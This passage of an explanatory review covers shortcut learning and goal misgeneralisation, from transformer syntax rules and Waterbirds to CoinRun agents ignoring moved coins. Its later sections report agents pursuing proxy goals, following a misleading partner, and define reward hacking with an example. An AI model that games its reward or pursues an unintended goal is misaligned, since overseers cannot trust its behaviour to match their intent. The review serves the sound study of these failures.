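Early results for transformers were similar. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found a strong preference for linear rules. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that such studies had stopped training too soon. Longer training raised average accuracy to 80% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, compared with less than 20% in earlier work. The improvement came long after accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off, so a developer who stopped training when it levelled off would have kept a network that used the wrong rule.

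Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers and found that those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. In the bracket task, the middle of the three depths was also the best.

The training objective matters as well as the length of training. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers for 300,000 steps with several objectives. Networks trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question averaged about 75% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Those trained to predict only the question, or only the missing auxiliary, generally did worse, although all the objectives gave near-perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. The hierarchical rule may be more useful when a network has to predict the whole sentence.

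A single network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that scored 30% on the separating sentences and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. One selection of heads scored 100%, and another scored 0% but still handled familiar sentences perfectly. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

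They also asked which kind of grammar explains the data most simply. Each grammar's score is the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for simpler grammars, plus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. On a training set with 120 sentence types, a hierarchical grammar scored −1,006 and a linear one −1,235. On a set with only 12 types, they scored −203 and −220, but a very simple grammar that lets any type of word follow any other scored higher, at −172. It fits the data badly, but with so few sentence types, the poor fit lowers its score less than the extra rules lower the scores of the other grammars.

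Transformers generalised hierarchically from the larger set but showed no preference between the rules after training on the smaller one. This is consistent with the idea that the best balance of simplicity and fit depends on the data, though two datasets are limited evidence.

### Sentences that change the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the question examples fixed and changed only the statements that the network learned to copy. They traced the choice of rule to *centre-embedded* statements, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here".

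When the copied statements included no centre-embedded ones, none of the networks trained from 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. Every network formed familiar questions perfectly, so the copying examples visibly affected only how the networks handled unfamiliar ones.

In some runs trained on a mixture of statements, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy never settled. It swung up and down during training while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. In the other runs, OOD accuracy settled at either 0% or 100%, even when the mixture was the same. An average over seeds would hide these differences, because a mean of 50% could come from networks that each follow one rule completely.

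The variety of the copied sentences also affected which rule networks learned. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical trees among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than 5 trees, networks applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With 5 to 20 they were often unstable, and with at least 50 they reliably learned the general rule. But when 99% of the copied statements had no centre-embedding, greater variety in the remaining 1% made networks settle on the linear rule.

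### Prediction in the language task

Li and colleagues repeated their prediction test on 79 transformers trained to form questions. The networks shared an architecture and differed essentially only in their seeds, so no one could tell from their settings which rule each had learned. The researchers looked for a head that, on familiar sentences, consistently attended to the main-clause auxiliary at the step just before the network began the question.

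Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. Judging from the reported success rates, about 45 of those 59 mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. Across all the networks, the chance of being hierarchical was about 67%. It rises only to 76% for a network with the head and falls to about 40% for one without it.

Making these heads' attention uniform changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. In this task, the heads neither suppressed the rule they predicted nor noticeably helped the network apply it.

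## Image and text classifiers that rely on shortcuts

The bracket and grammar experiments used training sets that researchers had designed to fit two rules. Ordinary datasets often contain the same ambiguity by accident. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier can label them correctly from the background alone. The background is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the conditions that matter.

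### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying shortcuts. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

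A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) right, but it would get every image in the two small groups wrong. Researchers therefore report both the average accuracy and the *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has a similar problem with hair colour. Only 1,387 of its 162,000 training images show blond men. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained to tell blond hair from dark hair averaged 94.6% accuracy but scored 40.4% on blond men. That is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the network seems to have treated signs that a person was male as evidence of dark hair. The average hardly reflects this failure because blond men are under 1% of the data.

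### Simple features and complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks prefer simple features even when complex ones also predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side of a point and all the negative ones on the other, and six pieces if the classes alternate in seven bands.

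Shah and colleagues built an image dataset that joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. The digit 0 always appears with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Their outputs hardly changed when the researchers replaced the photographs with random ones, but their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were random. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it was trained on the photographs alone.

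The digit was also slightly more reliable than the photograph for these networks, so ignoring the photograph did not reduce their in-distribution accuracy. In a test on artificial data, however, simplicity bias reduced in-distribution accuracy too. The simple feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the complex, seven-band features could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it relied on it exclusively and reached about 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay.

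It is harder to say how far this applies to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments use partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. For example, we can't count how many straight pieces a network needs to recognise a cow.

### Gradient starvation

Networks may neglect complex features because of *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Once a network can use one feature to classify an example, that example provides very little gradient for learning any others.

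Suppose every training example has a strong feature with value 3 and a weak feature with value 1, both pointing to the correct label. The model's score for that label is s = 3w₁ + w₂, and both weights start at zero. With logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^s).

1. At the start, s is 0 and this factor is 0.5. Gradient descent raises w₁ three times as fast as w₂, because the strong feature is three times as large.
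2. The weights keep this ratio, so s = 10w₂, and 90% of the score comes from the strong feature.
3. When w₂ reaches 0.5, the score is 5 and the factor has dropped to 0.007, about 1/75 of its initial value. Both weights almost stop growing.

If the weak feature were the only one, w₂ would have to reach 5 to give the same score, so the strong feature has reduced w₂ by 90%. On a new input where the strong feature is reversed and the weak one is still correct, the score is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model is confidently wrong.

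This gets worse as the strong feature gets stronger. If that feature's value is 5 instead of 3, w₂ is only 0.19 when the score reaches 5. *Gradient Starvation* defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two features of unequal strength in very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models.

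It also describes a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every game with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so it has almost no gradient left for learning chess.

This explains why learning slows after the network has found one good feature, but not why networks learn simple features first. In the example, the network learns the strong feature first because its values are larger. In real networks, part of the reason may be spectral bias, the tendency to fit broad patterns first.

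### One hundred copies of BERT

All of Shah's networks learned the same shortcut. On natural text, the random seed can affect how heavily a network relies on a shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. The training data, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the network has to predict whether the first implies the second. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier added on top.

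McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is *lexical overlap*, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The assumption fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The HANS rows below cover only pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
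|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all lexical-overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – Passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies behaved very similarly on familiar data. The average pair disagreed on only 6.9% of examples, although copies with their accuracy could have disagreed on up to 32%. This is another case of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, because held-out accuracy doesn't show which copies rely most on word overlap.

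Even the best copies did poorly on these HANS pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Changing the seed made little difference on some constructions. For example, every copy failed on passives, which suggests that the pretrained weights and the data led them all to the same mistake.

D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in systems closer to practical use, including ones for medical images and patient records. For example, they trained several copies of a retinal scan classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies performed about equally well on the standard test set, but their results varied more on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

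### Separate basins for different strategies

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss landscape has many equally attractive minima, so small random differences decide where training ends. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 copies. They mixed the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two copies in different proportions and measured the highest *barrier* on the straight path between them:

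$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\alpha L(\theta_1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\Big]$$

In the one-weight model from the first section, the bump between w = −1 and w = 1 is a barrier of height 1.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on lexical overlap with the five that did worst. MNLI loss stayed low along the path between two good copies or two bad ones, but it usually rose to form a barrier between a good copy and a bad one. They then sorted all the copies into two clusters using a related measure, the highest barrier on any part of the path. A copy's cluster, which indicates the basin it ended in, predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did, although the sorting used no HANS data.

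Copies in both basins used shortcuts. Those in the smaller basin treated a sentence roughly as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger one were more sensitive to grammar, but they tended to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it, so they would infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Longer training doesn't necessarily move a network to the better basin. On a similar task, recognising duplicate questions, networks near the edge of the worse cluster sometimes drifted towards the better one, but those near the centre of the worse cluster became more firmly settled there. One weakness in the evidence that basins correspond to strategies is that the two MNLI clusters also differed in accuracy on familiar data, so the basins may partly separate better-trained copies from worse ones.

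A barrier also doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions. In the two-weight model from the section on flat minima, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. Halfway between them, the product of the weights is about 3 instead of 1, so the loss rises to 4.1. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) therefore claims only that two networks rely on different features of the input if a barrier remains after allowing for such symmetries.

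Researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on photographs with a small box whose position revealed the label. The straight path between the two networks' weights crossed a barrier of high loss, even after they reordered the hidden units to make the networks match as closely as possible. But they easily found a curved path along which the loss stayed low, so the two strategies lie in one connected region of low loss.

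There is often no loss barrier between a fine-tuned network and its starting point. Lubana and colleagues also show that fine-tuning on clean data can leave a shortcut in place.

Most earlier work on image classifiers found only one basin, especially when the networks started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may depend more on local textures, whereas grammar applies to a whole sentence. They leave open whether image classifiers also have separate basins for different shortcuts.

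### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

The BERT results seem to conflict with *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a broad survey that compared many models on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy were usually more accurate out of distribution, and the relationship was nearly linear after a standard rescaling of both accuracies. It held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. For shifts like these, choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy is a reasonable way to choose the most robust one.

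Both results can be true. The survey covers models with very different accuracies, while the BERT copies span only 1.2 points on MNLI. A strong overall trend can leave large differences among models with the same held-out score. The size of these differences depends on the shift. The 50 ResNets in the first section varied little on ObjectNet but a lot on pixelated photographs. A strong correlation also doesn't mean that accuracy stays high, since every model could lose 30 points and the correlation would still be strong.

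Miller, Taori and colleagues found weaker correlations between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for images of tissue from a new hospital. This correlation can even reverse when a shortcut is more reliable than the intended feature in training but fails in the test. Colored MNIST was designed to have such a shortcut. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognises every digit scores 75%. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the label 80–90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. A rule that uses only colour therefore scores about 85% in training and 10% in the test.

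| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

These figures come from *Gradient Starvation*. No rule based on colour and digit shape can average more than 85% in training, so the network that reached 91.1% must also have memorised some labels. The main problem is that, even without memorisation, a developer who picked the classifier with the best in-distribution accuracy would pick the one that relies on colour.

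### Reweighting the groups

A direct remedy is to give rare groups more weight. If the four Waterbirds groups had equal total weight, each waterbird on land would count 62 times as much as each landbird on land, and the background rule's accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%. *Group DRO*, a method that concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss, raised accuracy on blond men in CelebA from 40.4% to 87.8%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.8%.

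Reweighting can fail in large networks because they can memorise the rare examples. Once the loss on the 56 waterbirds on land is almost zero, multiplying it by 62 makes little difference. In the linear setting that Soudry and colleagues studied, fixed weights on the examples don't change the maximum-margin solution. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who introduced Group DRO for neural networks, found that the method needed strong weight decay or early stopping to work well.

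Worst-group accuracy depends on which images each group contains as well as on the size of the groups. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to choose a smaller training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and changing the share of each group raised it to 63.7%. With those same shares, choosing difficult images gave 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

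A more serious limitation is that someone has to know what the shortcut is and label the groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still sorts methods by whether they use group labels in the training data, the validation data or both. If the rare groups are missing from the data, there are no examples to reweight. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* addresses this case by generating images with new backgrounds, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem.

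Spectral decoupling, proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, uses a training loss that doesn't need group labels. It penalises large output scores instead of large weights, which limits how far one feature can dominate. It raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%. It wouldn't help in the example with features of 3 and 1, because every input there has the same score. The penalty would stop both weights growing earlier but leave their ratio at 3 to 1.

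### Retraining the last layer

The network may already detect the bird but give the background too much weight in its final decision. *HSFM* (2026) describes this as a common cause of failure. If so, it should be enough to retrain the last layer on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from about 75% to about 93%.

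This works only if the earlier layers represent the intended feature well. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained small networks on Shah's pairs of digits and photographs, then trained a simple classifier to tell cars from trucks using the activity of the networks' middle layers. When the networks still relied on the digits, the classifier was right only 65% of the time, so a new last layer would have had little to use.

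### Penalties, diversity and more data

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses training data from several environments and penalises features whose relationship to the label changes between them. In Colored MNIST, the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while digit shape is equally reliable in both. IRM therefore favours shape, and it reached 67.1% accuracy in the test environment. But the researchers used that same environment to choose the settings for every method they compared, and a developer wouldn't have access to it.

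*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that compares such methods on seven datasets under the same tuning rules. No method in the original comparison beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Success on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that an invariance penalty will help with natural images.

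Another approach is to make networks learn more varied features. Yunis trained a network on Shah's pairs, identified the three most important input directions in each weight matrix, and trained a new network that couldn't use them, then repeated the process many times. In the early rounds, swapping the two digits made almost every answer wrong, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs made more than 70% of answers wrong. Error on ordinary test images also rose, because the later networks could no longer use the easier feature.

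This method failed on larger image networks, but a related one, which compares how networks represent different images, improved results there. In language modelling, none of the variants Yunis tried performed significantly better than a group of networks trained independently. He writes that he knows of no general solution to simplicity bias, and that practitioners currently rely on collecting enough data to cover many combinations of features.

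Larger and more varied training data have produced some of the biggest gains. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, an image classifier from OpenAI, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, CLIP matched the 76.2% ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-101 trained on them. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. CLIP had less opportunity to learn shortcuts specific to ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show that it avoids shortcuts in general. When the researchers fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine points, but average accuracy fell slightly on datasets whose images differ from ImageNet's.

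## The CoinRun agent and goal misgeneralisation

Shortcuts also occur in reinforcement learning. An agent that relies on one can carry out a long series of skilful actions that lead to the wrong place, whereas a classifier mislabels a picture. The best-known example comes from a simple video game called CoinRun.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents handle new levels. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle on the way or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed series of moves.

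Since the coin is always at the end, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward in every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random, reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

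The agent often touches the coin by accident on its way, so it is hard to say exactly how often it ignores the coin. In a replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent they trained to seek the coin, using their company's proprietary method, got it in 71.70%.

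Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested more directly whether the coin affects the agent's behaviour. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and made the coin invisible in some tests. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that treats it as invisible, so the coin may have had some influence.

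Langosco's agents ran past the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and a larger share made this rarer still. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level.

### Keys and misleading partners

In CoinRun, the unintended goal earns full reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze game, Keys and Chests, in which the unintended goal of collecting keys matches the reward less closely. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest.

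Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order without being told the order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information to detect the mistake.

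### Four kinds of failure

Shah and colleagues say that *goal misgeneralisation* has occurred when a system that behaved well in training meets three conditions in a new setting:

- It is still capable of achieving the intended goal. Provisionally, they count a system as capable of a task if a little further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well.
- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
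- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The first condition separates goal misgeneralisation from a loss of capability. When the researchers flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Standing still or moving at random usually earns a total of 0 or 1 in this game, while an agent that keeps its skills and follows the misleading partner earns a large negative total.

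The training reward was also correct in all these experiments, unlike in cases where the designer rewarded the wrong thing. *Reward hacking*, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward's definition. The table gives an example of each kind of failure. The second row is the real CoinRun experiment, and the other rows are invented variations on CoinRun.

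| Failure | Example | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of capability | After a change to the graphics, the agent runs into obstacles | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent dodges the obstacles but runs past the moved coin | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | The designer wants the coin but rewards reaching the end, so the agent runs past the coin | High |
| Reward hacking | A bug gives a reward at every touch of the coin, so the agent keeps touching it and never finishes the level | High |

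An agent that runs past the coin looks the same whether its designer rewarded the coin or the end of the level. If the designer rewarded the end of the level, they can correct the reward, but if they already rewarded the coin, they have to change something else, such as the training levels.

The distinction is harder to draw when people supply the reward. For example, Shah and colleagues couldn't tell whether a language model's advice on shoplifting was a case of goal misgeneralisation, because human raters might have rewarded such answers during training.

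### Does the agent have a goal?

Shah and colleagues use "goal" only to describe behaviour. They took inspiration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats a system as if it had goals when this helps explain what it does. Under their definition, a network's behaviour fits a goal if the network does the corresponding task well. The network doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it.

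This standard is easy to meet, since a ball rolling downhill is good at reaching the bottom. Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test, based on earlier work by Orseau, McGill and Legg. It compares two explanations for a path τ through an environment. Either the path comes from an *agent* pursuing some goal R, or it comes from a *device* following some fixed rule d:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau\mid R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d \eta(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

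Here η is the prior weight of each goal or rule. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and each device chose its next move based on what lay directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. For paths leading to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. The difference of 15.9 means odds of about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent explanation does well because assuming one of a few hundred possible goals is enough to predict nearly every move. For a policy that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the figures were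 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, which slightly favours a device.

The researchers generated these paths with hand-written rules, so the test shows that the formula can separate clear cases. They didn't apply it to the CoinRun network, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on which devices the test includes and how much weight each one gets. For example, a rule such as "go up, or right if something is in the way" would explain many walks to a top-right corner without assuming a goal.

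A similar objection is that the CoinRun agent only responds to visual features, so saying it has a "goal" adds nothing to the description. Its network has no memory and chooses each action from the current picture. *Understanding RL Vision*, which examines a different CoinRun network, notes that randomly generated levels encourage a network to recognise the kinds of object in the game. A network that recognises obstacles could then play well by running right and jumping when necessary.

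Some of Langosco's results support the objection. The training method uses two connected networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible there. If the actor had been steering towards the state the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the final wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

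Keys and Chests gives an even clearer example. The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. We would expect this from an agent that moves towards anything that looks like a key, but not from one whose goal is to have many keys.

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. The training reward didn't distinguish between shape and colour, so whether this counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on which one the designer cared about.

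Still, "move right" is a useful description, because it correctly predicts where the agent will go in thousands of levels it has never seen. It is a hypothesis about behaviour that a new test can refute, as the passable wall refuted "reach the wall". A stronger claim would be that the network contains a goal and searches for ways to achieve it, which researchers call *mesa-optimisation*. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate this.

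### Rare levels and worst-case regret

Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked because the researchers knew that its position mattered. Group DRO for image classifiers also requires researchers to know in advance what matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training objective that automatically favours levels like those with the moved coin.

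A *distinguishing* level is one where an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall short on the true goal. In CoinRun, these are levels with the coin away from the end. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so distinguishing levels can have little effect on what the agent learns if they are rare.

Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, that achieving the true goal always earns a reward of 1, and that a policy following the proxy goal earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. That policy's average reward in training is 0.99, only 0.01 below the maximum. Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so it could easily end with this policy. If 90% of the levels are distinguishing when the agent is in use, its average reward drops to 0.10.

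The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is how far its expected reward V falls below the best that any policy could earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose average regret is lowest under the worst possible mixture of levels Λ:

$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\,[G(\pi;\theta)]$$

For the proxy policy, the worst mixture contains only distinguishing levels, and the regret is 1. Suppose a policy pursues the true goal in a fraction q of distinguishing levels. Its average regret in training is 0.01(1 − q), but its worst-case regret is 1 − q. Raising q from 0 to 0.5 lowers the average regret by 0.005 and the worst-case regret by 0.5. Any value of q, even 0, brings the policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible average regret, but q must be at least 0.99 to bring it within 0.01 of the lowest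 possible worst-case regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best average reward still follows the proxy goal everywhere. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds one depends on its inductive bias. But every policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of levels, because no mixture the agent later meets can be worse than the worst case.

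Training on the levels with the highest regret avoids impossible levels, such as those where walls surround the coin. Every policy earns 0 in an impossible level, so regret there is also 0, and training on it would teach the agent nothing. Training on the levels where the agent earns the least reward might seem simpler, but it could select these impossible levels.

The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels that training could include. It assumes that the reward is correct in all of them, so minimax regret can't correct a reward that is wrong in the unusual levels it selects. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, although a weaker version holds without this.

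### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three 13-by-13 grid worlds with a mouse as the agent. They varied the share of distinguishing levels to find the share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
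| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so no single share is safe for every task.

The alternative methods approximate minimax regret with a program called the *adversary*, which chooses the training levels. The simpler version, PLR⊥, alternates between sampling new levels and training on old ones:

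1. It generates new levels in the usual proportions and estimates the agent's regret in each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a store.
3. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their estimates.

A second version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the results if their estimated regret is high. Both methods require a value for the best possible reward in a level. In practice, they estimate this as the highest reward the agent has earned there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact value.

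These methods usually trained agents on distinguishing levels far more often than chance would. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all of them led to the intended behaviour when only 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact values was the most reliable, and worked well in all three environments even when only 0.001% of the generated levels were distinguishing.

The weaker methods failed when the share of distinguishing levels was low enough, although in theory the share shouldn't matter. They failed because the adversary has to encounter a level before it can store it. If no generated levels are distinguishing, PLR⊥ can't find any. ACCEL could still succeed in that case, but only when its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. So a person still has to let the program change the cheese's position.

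The practical estimate of regret caused a different problem in the keys-and-chests maze, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent is unlikely to do well by chance, so its best past result may be far below what is possible. For example, if it could open three chests but has never opened more than one, opening one again gives an estimated regret of zero, and the adversary discards a useful level. Using exact regret values fixed this, but calculating them involved up to 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level, even in this small maze.

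The cheese-on-a-dish result also depends on how the researchers encoded the mouse's input, which is a stack of grids that mark the positions of objects. To encourage the mouse to follow the dish, they used six identical grids for the dish but only one for the cheese. The experiment therefore shows that the remedy can overcome a strong proxy, but it doesn't measure how often such proxies arise.

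## Predicting an agent's goals from its training history

The agents in CoinRun and the cheese mazes each learned a single task, but developers often train a system in several stages with different objectives. A goal from an early stage might still affect the system's behaviour after a later one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one or two kinds of object in turn, then tried to predict from this history which objects each agent would pursue in new mazes. They call the general problem *goal generalisation*, which includes goal misgeneralisation.

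### The mazes and the tests

Each maze is a grid of 8 by 8 squares, about a fifth of them walls, and a program generates a new one for every episode. The agent sees the maze as a picture and moves one square at a time. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach it. The episode ends at the goal or after 200 moves.

The goal is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, coloured black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then fine-tuned a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one colour channel of the picture, so the results for blue should mirror those for red. Agents whose training mazes also contained a *distractor*, an object that doesn't affect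 the reward, brought the total to 298. Every agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights, and each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

Each test maze contained two of 24 objects. Twelve were the goals from training. The other 12 had never been goals in training, and were green, had one of two new shapes (a circle or a hollow diamond), or both. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time without reaching either.

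### Consistent choices between unfamiliar objects

An agent's choices could have been erratic in these tests. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

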